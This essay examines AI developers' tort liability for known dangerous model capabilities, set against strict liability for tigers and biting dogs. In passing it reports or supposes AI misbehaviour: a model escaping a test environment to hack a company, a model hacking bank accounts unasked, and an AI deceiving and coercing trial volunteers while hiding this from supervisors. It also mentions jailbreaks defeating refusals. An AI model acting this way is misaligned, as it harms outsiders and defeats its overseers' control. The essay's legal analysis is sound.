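# Duty of care for known dangerous AI capabilities, and the comparison with keeping a tiger

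## What a duty of care is and what developers know about their models

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure other people. Drivers owe it to pedestrians, and doctors owe a version of it to their patients. Companies that train large AI models also owe it to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, though courts have hardly begun to work out what it requires of them. The hard case is a company that tests its own model and finds that the model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. It is unclear whether the company must then stop other people from using that ability to do harm, and who must pay if someone does harm with it anyway.

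People often compare the developer to someone who keeps a tiger and must pay for any harm it does, however good the cage. That comparison is hard to judge without knowing how the law treats ordinary accidents and what a developer learns from testing a model.

### Negligence

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the law will remedy, usually with money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes tort law as made mainly by state judges, case by case, with legislatures adding to it later. An injured person therefore does not need a statute about AI to sue an AI company. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls tort liability "ambient" because it applies by default unless a law explicitly removes it, and he knows of no US law that does so for software.

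Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove duty, breach, damage and causation.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone suffers physical injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. This duty does not depend on a contract, so a hospital can sue an AI company it has never bought anything from.

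A defendant breaches the duty of care when their conduct falls short of reasonable care, which doesn't require perfection. Fathom, an AI policy group, notes that driving at night is risky but not necessarily negligent, whereas driving far over the speed limit at night on a winding residential road could well be. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of the precaution the defendant left out. They also look at what the rest of the industry does. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence.

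The damage has to be of a kind the law recognises. Bodily injury and damage to property count, but lost money on its own often does not. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a consumer, and concludes that the consumer would have no negligence claim against the developer under existing US law. The same gap affects claims over cyberattacks, where a patient whose treatment stops halfway has a much better claim than a clinic that loses a week's fees.

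Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between them is direct enough. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause, and it typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. If another person deliberately did the harm, the defendant can argue that this intervening act breaks the connection. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend in US courts is to accept that argument when the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. They add that foreseeability is a flexible idea and that states may well reach different conclusions.

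### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all reasonable care. US law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when the people doing them are careful. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of strict liability, a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Van der Merwe and colleagues think training frontier models could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, since only a few firms do it and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. But they also report that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities, and typically do not impose strict liability on a manufacturer for a dangerous object that has left its control. It is not obvious how that last point applies to a model that the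 developer hosts and customers use over the internet.

Products liability is a separate body of rules for commercial sellers. The victim must show that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to show that the seller was careless. The rules mix strict and negligence-like standards, and the mix varies by state, so the term "strict liability", which people often use for them, is only partly right.

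The requirement that a product be "defective" is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities, because a model that is extremely good at finding software flaws is not malfunctioning when it finds one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can cover the careless entrustment of highly dangerous but nondefective models, but that products liability will struggle to. A victim could reply that the missing safeguard is itself the defect, and US courts have recently considered suits against manufacturers of other products on roughly that theory.

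It is also unclear whether US law treats a model as a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and he regards ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, but only if their product is defective. The law firm Covington (2025) lists AI and other software among the products the directive covers. The rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026).

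In England, negligence is the main route to compensation where the parties have no contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which prepares statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI harms in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports its conclusion that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But another law firm, Stevens & Bolton, points out that the statement is not binding and covers only non-deliberate harm. It therefore leaves open whether the developer is liable when a customer sets out to attack someone. A developer will also find it hard to call a use unforeseeable if its own testers have already demonstrated it.

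### How developers find out what a model can do

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a vast array of numbers that no human chose, whereas a conventional program does what its programmers wrote. Ramakrishnan describes how training produces these weights. They begin more or less at random. A learning algorithm repeatedly feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming.

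A model that becomes very good with code can learn to break into networks without an engineer writing down how. Because the weights are largely unreadable to people, the developer cannot find this ability by inspecting them and has to test the model.

In a capability test, researchers give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. To test hacking, they might give it a flawed program and check whether it finds the flaw and writes code that takes advantage of it (an exploit). They try to get the best performance they can, since an attacker would. They may train the model a little further on relevant examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it run commands and use tools (scaffolding). Other tests measure propensity, which is how often the model does something harmful when nobody is trying to make it.

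Capability tests can show quite reliably that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are much less reliable for showing that it lacks one. A small amount of fine-tuning or scaffolding can considerably improve the performance of a model that failed a test, and Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective techniques may be discovered only after release.

Developers publish some of what they find about their models. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models could do so. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These are the companies' own claims, and companies that sell AI have some reason to advertise how capable their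 models are. That scarcely matters for liability, because a company that has announced a capability can hardly tell a court that it didn't know about it. In less clear cases, it is harder to decide what counts as knowing.

### Safeguards, hosted models and open weights

Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and verify users' identities before giving them access to riskier functions. It can also watch for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

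Most of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Customers of a hosted model send requests through a website or a programming interface and never have access to the weights. The developer can monitor what customers are doing, cut one of them off, change the model's behaviour or withdraw the model. Ramakrishnan considers the available protections "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial.

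Open weights remove nearly all of that control. Once the developer posts the weights online, anyone can download and copy them, and a person with modest technical skill can fine-tune the refusals away without the developer seeing it. Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can study a model's internals in ways that a hosted service does not normally permit, and fewer capabilities end up in the hands of a few large firms. But if the model has a known dangerous capability, the developer cannot recall the copies to contain it.

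Developers can also give different people different levels of access. They might let the operators of critical infrastructure use a new model first, so that those operators can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. This works because attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws. Restricting that ability to hinder attackers therefore also withholds it from some defenders, and anyone writing a liability rule has to take this into account.

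A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can do anything with them that an open release would have allowed, so protecting the weights from theft is also a safeguard, even if the company never plans to release them.

### Misuse, autonomous misbehaviour and the hospital example

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. Autonomous misbehaviour means a model acting harmfully without any user asking it to. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly distinguishes a system that escapes its developer's control from one that somebody steals and misuses. It also stresses that risks arise during development, not only after customers adopt a system.

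Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate developer liability with cases that show how the two differ. In one, a bad actor builds a damaging computer worm with the help of a model that lacked reasonable safeguards. In another, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts without being told to break the law. In a third, researchers prompt a model to write a worm during a test, and the worm escapes. They think the developer is plausibly liable in all three, but they assume each time that it failed to take due care, and the disputes are about what happens when that assumption is doubtful.

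Suppose a developer hosts a general-purpose model, and its tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The developer records the result, trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, sets up monitoring, and offers the model to customers.

In version A, a customer gets around the refusals and uses the model to take down a hospital's computer systems, which delays treatment and harms patients. The customer intended the attack, and the hospital had no dealings with the developer. In a negligence case, the parties would argue about whether the safeguards were reasonable and whether the customer's crime breaks the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. They would also argue about whether better safeguards would have stopped this attacker, or whether he would have done the same with another tool.

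In version B, the developer is running an internal test of the same model in an environment that should be closed off from the internet. The model gets out and breaks into an outside company's systems, though nobody asked it to. Something like this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. The developer cannot blame a customer's crime, so the main question is whether it contained the test with reasonable care. Products liability probably doesn't apply, since the harm did not come from anything the developer sold. If the outside company lost only money, it may also struggle to show the kind of damage the law requires.

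People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about who should pay. Weil defends the view closest to the tiger comparison, that the developer should pay for the harm its dangerous model causes even if its precautions were reasonable. Ramakrishnan would make negligence the foundation of liability, so that the developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Others would hold the misuser responsible and spare the maker of the general-purpose model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a similar position in 2024, arguing that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Fathom wants experts to set standards of care in advance and update them, because a lawsuit comes only after the injury and leaves the decision to judges and jurors who do not know the field.

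## How the law treats people who keep tigers and dogs known to bite

The tiger in the comparison comes from an old part of tort law on harm done by animals. Someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the harm it does, whatever he knew about that animal. If the species is normally harmless, as dogs are, he is strictly liable only if he knew that the particular animal was dangerous.

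### Dangerous species

English judges had settled the rule for dangerous species by the end of the nineteenth century. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), Mr Justice Brett said that the owner of an animal that is fierce by nature, such as a tiger, is liable without any evidence that he knew of the danger. The leading case is *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), in which an elephant on show to the public attacked a man. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that people must go by the experience of mankind, in a passage the Court of Appeal quoted in *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940). If that experience shows a class of animals to be dangerous, anyone who keeps one "takes the risk of any damage it may do", even if his own animal is tame.

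The rule is now statutory in England and Wales, where section 2(1) of the *Animals Act 1971* makes a keeper liable for any damage that an animal of a dangerous species causes. A species counts as dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults, unless restrained, are likely to cause severe damage, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The keeper is liable even if he took every precaution against escape, and even if he did not realise that the animal was dangerous, as Lord Nicholls explained in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

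American lawyers usually start from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. A Restatement doesn't bind a court until the court adopts it. Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials, *Strict Liability*, reproduce the relevant parts of the third and latest version. Under section 22, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.

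The outcome therefore depends on the animal's category, which is sometimes debatable. In *McQuaker*, a camel at a zoo reached over a wire-netting fence and badly injured a visitor's hand. The Court of Appeal awarded him nothing. It classed the camel as domestic because witnesses had testified that camels no longer live wild anywhere in the world. The witnesses were wrong, since a few wild camels survive in the Gobi desert. There was also no evidence that the zoo's owner knew this camel or camels in general to bite. Without that knowledge he had no reason to build a better fence, so the negligence claim failed too. The result would probably be different under the 1971 Act, because the test is now whether the species is commonly domesticated in the British Islands.

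The usual justification for making even a careful keeper pay is that courts in negligence cases mostly consider how he kept the tiger, and hardly consider whether he should have had one. The American judge Richard Posner made this point in a 1995 asbestos case, using the example of a tiger kept in a backyard. He wanted the owner to take due care and also to "consider seriously the possibility of getting rid of the tiger altogether". An owner has much more reason to do so if he must pay for every injury than if he can escape liability by building a good cage.

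Other justifications for strict liability are vaguer. The Scottish Law Commission noted in its *Report on Civil Liability in Relation to Animals* (1985) that some people think it makes keepers more careful. But the Commission added that courts already demand more care where the risk is greater, so the practical difference between negligence and strict liability is smaller than it looks. In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009), Kenneth Simons asks whether the rules on animals and abnormally dangerous activities have a principled basis. He quotes the Restatement's drafters, who describe a range of specific doctrines rather than a single rule. Posner's reasoning seems to fit many risky things besides tigers, but courts have not extended strict liability to most of them.

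### Animals known to be dangerous

Lawyers call the rule for normally harmless animals the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". It dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Scottish jurist Stair wrote that the owner of an ox "accustomed to push" must restrain it or pay for the damage.

The classic English case is *May v Burdett* (1846), which was about a bite from a pet monkey. *Popplewell v. Pierce*, a Massachusetts decision of 1852, quotes Lord Denman's rule from that case. Someone who keeps an animal knowing that it is accustomed to biting people is, on the face of it, liable to anyone it attacks, and the victim need not allege negligence. The case became the basis of the rule about dogs, although later lawyers have generally put monkeys in the same class as tigers.

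Judges explained the rule by saying that the owner's fault lay in choosing to keep the animal. The New York court in *Muller v. McKesson* (1878) wrote that "the negligence consists in keeping such an animal." In an 1881 case that the Scottish Law Commission quotes, a Scottish judge said that someone who knows his dog is ferocious must make it perfectly secure or not keep it, and that trying to secure it does not excuse him.

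Under section 23 of the third Restatement, the owner is strictly liable only if he knows or has reason to know that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm comes from those tendencies. In *Gruber v. YMCA of Greater Indianapolis* (2015), decided by the Indiana Court of Appeals, a pig at a summer camp put its head through the bars of its pen and grabbed an eleven-year-old boy's hand. The pig had never hurt anyone. The boy and his mother accepted that this defeated their claim under the existing rule and asked the court to impose strict liability for every domestic animal except cats and dogs, but the court declined. For dogs, many US states have gone further than the common law and passed statutes that make the owner liable for a first bite.

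The Scottish Law Commission found that Scots common law required the owner to have actual knowledge of at least one earlier incident, but that courts accepted very little evidence of it. Some judges even admitted evidence of what the animal did after the injury. Courts could also attribute an employee's knowledge to his employer. The Commission thought these doctrines were moving towards a rule that the keeper is liable if he *should* have known, which is close to ordinary negligence. The text of the *Animals Act 1971* is narrower. It requires that the keeper knew of the animal's characteristics, but treats him as knowing what his employee knew while in charge of the animal, and what a child under sixteen in his household knew if the child also kept it.

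The earlier behaviour also had to resemble the later harm. English courts held that knowing a dog attacked other animals was not enough to make its owner liable if it later attacked a person, although knowing that it attacked people was enough if it later attacked an animal. The dog did not have to be bad-tempered, though. In 1915 a Scottish judge suggested that an owner could be liable for a friendly dog if he knew it habitually rushed at cyclists.

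In *Mirvahedy*, the House of Lords took the English rule much further. In August 1996, an unknown cause frightened three horses in Devon, and they stampeded through an electric fence and a wooden one. They ran nearly a mile to a main road, where one of them collided with Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. He sued the owners in negligence for poor fencing and lost. He also claimed under section 2(2) of the 1971 Act, which covers characteristics that are not normal for the species "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". Bolting is normal for a terrified horse, and the owners knew that. The Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the Lords held the owners strictly liable by three votes to two, although they had not been careless.

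An American owner would have had a better argument, because section 23 of the Restatement applies only to tendencies abnormal for the category. Lord Nicholls saw policy arguments on both sides. Someone who chooses to keep an animal that he knows can be dangerous should perhaps bear the loss, but the ordinary risks of common animals are also part of "the normal give and take of life". He left that choice to Parliament. The government has since consulted in 2009 on changing the Act, and two Bills have been proposed, but Rachael Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for Animals*, reports that no change followed.

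### A tiger case from Indiana

Civil courts seldom hear cases about tigers. In *Lewis v. Oeming* (1983), a case about a Siberian tiger that mauled a man, the judge in the Alberta Court of Queen's Bench remarked on how unusual the trial was. The Indiana Court of Appeals wrote one of the fuller opinions in *Irvine v. Rare Feline Breeding* (1997).

Mosella Schaffer had lived for thirty years on a fifty-acre farm, where she raised zebras, llamas, kangaroos and, from 1970, Siberian tigers. She had planned to breed and sell the animals but found many of them hard to part with. Scott Irvine heard about them from a friend who rented a room on the farm, and visited several dozen times over two years. Visitors occasionally petted the tigers through the fence.

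On 2 December 1995, Irvine spent the afternoon drinking with a friend at the farm. The friend left for a party and told Irvine he could sleep on the couch. That evening, Irvine walked through Schaffer's house to the back yard, put a couple of fingers through the wire and scratched a male tiger. When a commotion from a female tiger made him look away, the male pulled Irvine's arm through a two-by-six-inch opening. Schaffer came out, banged on the fence, freed Irvine and drove him to hospital. Irvine, who had no insurance, had six operations in thirteen days.

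Irvine sued for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and asked for an early ruling that Schaffer could not defend the strict liability claim by arguing that Irvine had accepted the risk. Schaffer replied that Indiana had never adopted strict liability for wild animals. The Indiana Court of Appeals held that strict liability for wild animals was the law in Indiana, although it could find no earlier Indiana case that had applied it to a true wild animal attack. It also adopted the exceptions in the second Restatement, which left two factual disputes for trial, so Irvine did not get the early ruling.

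One question was whether Irvine had permission to be in the back yard, which Schaffer denied. The other was whether he had knowingly and unreasonably put himself within the tiger's reach. There was evidence that someone at the Indianapolis Zoo, where he volunteered, had told him not to have contact with tigers, and that he knew the same tiger had once grabbed another man's thumb. But Schaffer and others had petted the tiger safely, and Irvine may have been too drunk to weigh the danger. The appeal did not settle who would pay. Because Irvine could succeed on strict liability without proving that anything was wrong with the fence, the argument was mostly about his own conduct.

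### Exceptions to strict liability

Under the second Restatement, someone who knowingly and unreasonably puts himself within reach of a confined animal cannot recover, and a lion tamer may lose his claim because he accepted the risk of the job. A victim who failed to notice the animal can still recover. Trespassers cannot recover under strict liability. The third Restatement is more lenient toward careless victims, reducing their damages in proportion to their share of the responsibility.

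The English exceptions are similar, and cover damage wholly due to the victim's own fault, risks they voluntarily accepted, and most injuries to trespassers. But English law gives an employed lion tamer more protection. Under section 6(5) of the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper's employee does not voluntarily accept a risk merely because it comes with the job.

American courts also generally require that the harm come from whatever makes the animal dangerous. The Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a guide to jury instructions, states this limit for wild animals. Indiana judges relied on it in a 1904 case about a bear whose dangerous nature had not caused the injury. In England, the keeper of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. Oxford University Press's *Additional Chapter*, a supplement to a tort textbook, gives the example of an elephant that causes damage by stumbling. Lord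 Nicholls said in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* that the owner of a cow that falls on someone may not be strictly liable, because all cows are heavy all the time.

Zoos are a partial exception in the United States. Some courts have required visitors to prove negligence, particularly where a legislature had authorised the zoo for the public's benefit. New York's Appellate Division took that approach in *Guzzi v New York Zoological Society* (1920), a case about a bear. These courts seem to reason that they should not treat keeping the animal as a wrong in itself when the public's representatives have asked for it. The English Act has no exception for zoos, so the owner of a private zoo faces the same liability as someone who keeps a tiger in his garden.

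### When someone else frees or provokes the animal

Sometimes a third person sets off the attack. In *Baker v Snell* (1908), the owner of a dog he knew to be savage left it with a barman, who was supposed to exercise it early and chain it up before other people were about. One morning the barman brought it into the kitchen, bet that it wouldn't bite anyone there, then let it go and encouraged it. It bit a housemaid. The English Court of Appeal allowed her claim against the owner to go to a new trial. Two of the three judges thought the barman's deliberate act was no defence, because the owner kept such a dog at his peril, but the third would not go that far. Since the barman was the owner's employee and had charge of the dog, the case is weaker authority on attacks set off by strangers than the majority's broad language suggests.

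In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), the Queen's Bench Division held a circus strictly liable for an injury caused by its tame elephant. A third person, who was careless at worst, had brought a dog into a funfair booth despite a ban on dogs. The dog upset the elephant as it passed, and the elephant knocked down the booth, injuring a woman inside. The elephant appeared more frightened than savage. The judge followed *Baker v Snell* in holding the circus liable. According to Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, the elephant's training made no difference because elephants are wild animals in law.

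American law on careless strangers is much the same. Section 510(a) of the second Restatement, which the judges quoted in *Irvine*, holds the possessor of a wild animal strictly liable even if the harm would not have happened without the "unexpectable" innocent, negligent or reckless conduct of a third person. If a visitor leaves the tiger's gate open, the keeper is liable even if nobody could have predicted it, though that might have helped him a great deal in a negligence case.

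The list in section 510(a) does not include deliberate conduct, so the section does not settle whether a keeper is still strictly liable if a vandal cuts the lock to see what happens, or a man lets the tiger loose on someone he hates. In their parallel rule for abnormally dangerous activities, the drafters expressly declined to take a position on intentional acts by third persons, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016). A keeper would argue that the criminal caused the harm. The victim could reply that a tiger's keeper takes on the responsibility of keeping criminals away from it.

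The English statute has no exception for the acts of strangers, so the keeper appears to be liable whether the stranger was careless or malicious, unless a court finds that the animal did not really cause the damage. Under Scots common law, by contrast, the intervention of a third party was a complete defence even to strict liability, according to the Scottish Law Commission. The two legal systems disagreed sharply on this point although they are closely related and worked from much the same old cases. Parliament replaced the Scottish rules with a statute in 1987.

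### Licences, insurance and bans

A lawsuit begins only after the animal has hurt someone, and the victim gets nothing if the keeper has no money. Legislators have therefore added controls that apply from the day a person acquires the animal.

In Great Britain, the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 makes it an offence to keep a tiger or any other listed animal without a licence from the local council. The council must consider a vet's inspection report and be satisfied that the applicant is suitable and that the accommodation will prevent escape. The licence holder must insure against liability for damage the animal causes. Zoos have a separate licensing system. A keeper who follows every licence condition can still be sued and remains strictly liable under the 1971 Act. The Scottish Law Commission discussed compulsory insurance for animals in general but made no specific proposal.

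Posner hoped that having to pay damages would make an owner think about giving up his tiger. Congress went further with the Big Cat Public Safety Act of 2022, which bans private possession and breeding of tigers, lions and other big cats, with exceptions that include qualifying sanctuaries and federally licensed exhibitors. People who already owned a big cat could keep it if they registered it with the US Fish and Wildlife Service by June 2023, but they may not breed it or let the public touch it. Exhibitors may not allow public contact either, and must keep visitors at least fifteen feet away or behind a permanent barrier. Schaffer would break the law today by letting visitors pet her tigers, even if nobody got hurt.

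## The case for making developers pay for all harm from dangerous capabilities

A tiger's owner who must pay for any harm it does has a reason to consider whether to keep it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants AI developers to have the same kind of reason to consider whether to release a powerful model. He would make them pay for the harm their models do to outsiders, however careful they were, and require them to carry insurance. He would also let juries award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe.

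In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that the developer and its customers share the gains from a model, while many of the people it might injure have no dealings with either. Economists call a cost imposed on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. Governments can do this for carbon dioxide with a tax, because every ton does much the same damage. Lawsuits would work poorly there, because no flood victim could trace their loss to one car. Weil argues that lawsuits suit AI better than a tax, because nobody can measure in advance how much risk a particular model creates, but after an injury the victim can often tell which model caused it.

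### What negligence cases leave out

If a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether his trip was worth the danger to people on foot. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. The victim would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. The court would probably not examine the decision to release the model.

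This matters most when the known precautions do not work well. Weil imagines that OpenAI puts a new model through all the standard training and testing, and that someone then jailbreaks it to run an enormous internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the guardrails were unlikely to hold. He also considers a model with a demonstrated ability to contribute to a major cyberattack or help build a biological weapon. Even the best available safeguards might not stop someone from using it to shut down a city's power grid, so the responsible course may be to hold the model back until better ones exist. If the law only requires best practice, the developer has little legal reason to wait.

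Weil may be taking too narrow a view of negligence. Under a comment in the second Restatement of Torts, if an activity's value does not justify its risk, "it may be negligence merely to carry it on" (quoted in Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, 2024). A court could therefore find that releasing a model was negligent in itself. Weil's claim is about what courts usually do, and he accepts that the formal rules do not limit them to small precautions. But a victim relying on this comment would have to persuade a judge or jury that the developer should not have released the model at all, which would be hard.

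Products liability does not help much either. Weil explains in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that most AI claims would allege a defective design, and that the victim would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to build a safer model of the same kind, the claim fails.

Strict liability would also spare victims the difficulty of proving that a developer was careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, points out that the evidence about how a developer trained and tested its model is mostly inside the company. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that people injured in a catastrophe should not have to reconstruct those decisions to be compensated. Judges and juries would also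 not need to decide what reasonable care means in a field where the experts disagree.

In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil illustrated the incentive problem with a model whose release has a 50 percent chance of making a company $100 billion and a one in a million chance of killing everyone. The expected profit is $50 billion. One millionth of eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which come to $80 billion at about $10 million per life, roughly the figure that US regulators use. The calculation leaves out customers' gains and future generations, but it shows how a risk can be worth taking for the company but bad for everyone else. Weil wants the company to be as cautious as it would be if it owned the world and could lose all of it.

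One objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only where the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, and that society should want developers to slow down in those cases. He would use grants and prizes to reward developers for benefits to people who do not pay for them.

### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

In 2024 Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. The company opposed the bill as then drafted, preferring that the state hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than prescribe particular safety techniques or penalise companies before anything had gone wrong. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to a catastrophe,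 even if a customer or someone else downstream had partly caused it.

Weil agreed with Anthropic that deterrence is better than detailed rules, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. But he thought a best-practice standard was too weak. He cited Anthropic's own description of AI safety as a young field in which "best practices are the subject of original scientific research", and argued that a developer could follow every best practice, release a model that was still unsafe, and owe nothing to the people it injured.

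He also objected that liability for actual catastrophes comes too late for the worst ones. Nobody can sue after human extinction. If a model killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the developer and most victims would get very little.

Weil and Anthropic would both make a careless developer share the cost of someone else's misuse. They disagree about whether a developer that took every known precaution should also pay. Such cases may be rare in an industry with mature safety methods, but they could be fairly common with new dangerous capabilities, because nobody has had time to find out which safeguards work.

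### Harms too large to pay for

Ordinary tort damages are compensatory, meaning they aim to put the victim back where they were before the injury. They work as a deterrent only if the defendant can pay them. Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies currently cover around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. A developer that would go bankrupt paying for 1,000 deaths has no additional financial incentive to prevent 100,000.

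Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every plant operator must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all licensed operators contribute up to a limit. Henson recommends a similar scheme for AI, including the cap on liability, so that victims get paid quickly and the industry can keep growing. Weil rejects the cap. He thinks it makes sense if the only purpose is compensation, but it frees developers from paying for the largest losses, which he most wants them to prevent.

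Weil's alternative is to make developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The people who deployed the system could not have been confident that it would misbehave only in this limited way.

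Suppose 100 victims each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the victims, who would each receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as their $100,000.

A $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full expected cost only if it was certain to face such a lawsuit. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be ten times as large, $20 billion, which is more than the developer could insure against. The approach therefore depends on near misses being much more likely than catastrophes.

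If near misses are N times as likely as a catastrophe that would cost L, the developer has to pay L ÷ N for each near miss. If it can pay at most M in one case, the largest catastrophe the system can cover is N × M. Weil illustrates the rule with ratios of 1,000 to one and ten to one. The table assumes a developer can pay at most $10 billion in one case.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest loss covered |
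|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $100 billion |

If there were only ten near misses for each catastrophe, covering a $1 trillion loss would require an award of $100 billion per near miss, and the developer could pay only a tenth of each award.

Nobody knows the real ratio. A model that misbehaves clumsily might cause many small accidents before a big one, but a more capable model might behave well until it could do something much worse. Misuse could produce near misses too. If a criminal gets past a model's safeguards and attacks one small clinic, a jury could ask what would have happened if he had chosen a national hospital network. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if such warnings are rare, in which case he would consider other measures, such as requiring official approval before release.

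Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore award the most damages in cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Juries would have to estimate that reduction as well as the probability of a disaster that did not happen. He admits that this is hard, but regulators must make similar guesses before anything has gone wrong when they decide how strict to be. Juries would hear from experts on both sides, and he thinks their estimates can be rough as long as they do not consistently err in one direction.

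The legal barriers are serious. US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil does not expect courts to abandon these limits. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, but the US Constitution would still restrict the size of awards. A developer that knows its model has a dangerous capability may be more likely than most defendants to face punitive damages, because releasing a model after learning that its safeguards fail is closer to recklessness than an ordinary oversight is.

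All this assumes that developers take the risk seriously, and some do not. Weil would therefore require liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible would still have to convince an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating losses, or find investors willing to put up the money. If it could do neither, it could not release the model, which makes the insurer something close to a private regulator. Insurers would need better ways of testing models before they could set sensible prices.

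### Whether existing law already allows strict liability

The basic part of Weil's proposal, strict liability for harm that developers can pay for, might not need a new statute. Courts could decide that training and releasing some AI models is an abnormally dangerous activity. Section 520 of the second Restatement, which most US courts follow, lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or other property
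- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A court does not need to find all six, but one is generally not enough. Henson reports that most courts first ask whether reasonable care can remove the risk. If it can, they apply negligence and usually do not consider the rest.

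Henson applies the test to software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software estimated patients' needs from their past medical spending. Black patients had spent less, partly because they had less access to care, so the software passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it chose. When researchers and the manufacturer tried a different measure, the bias fell by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as risk that reasonable care cannot remove, and concludes that three of the six factors favour strict liability. The example is not very convincing, because one design change removed most of the bias, which suggests that care was working rather well.

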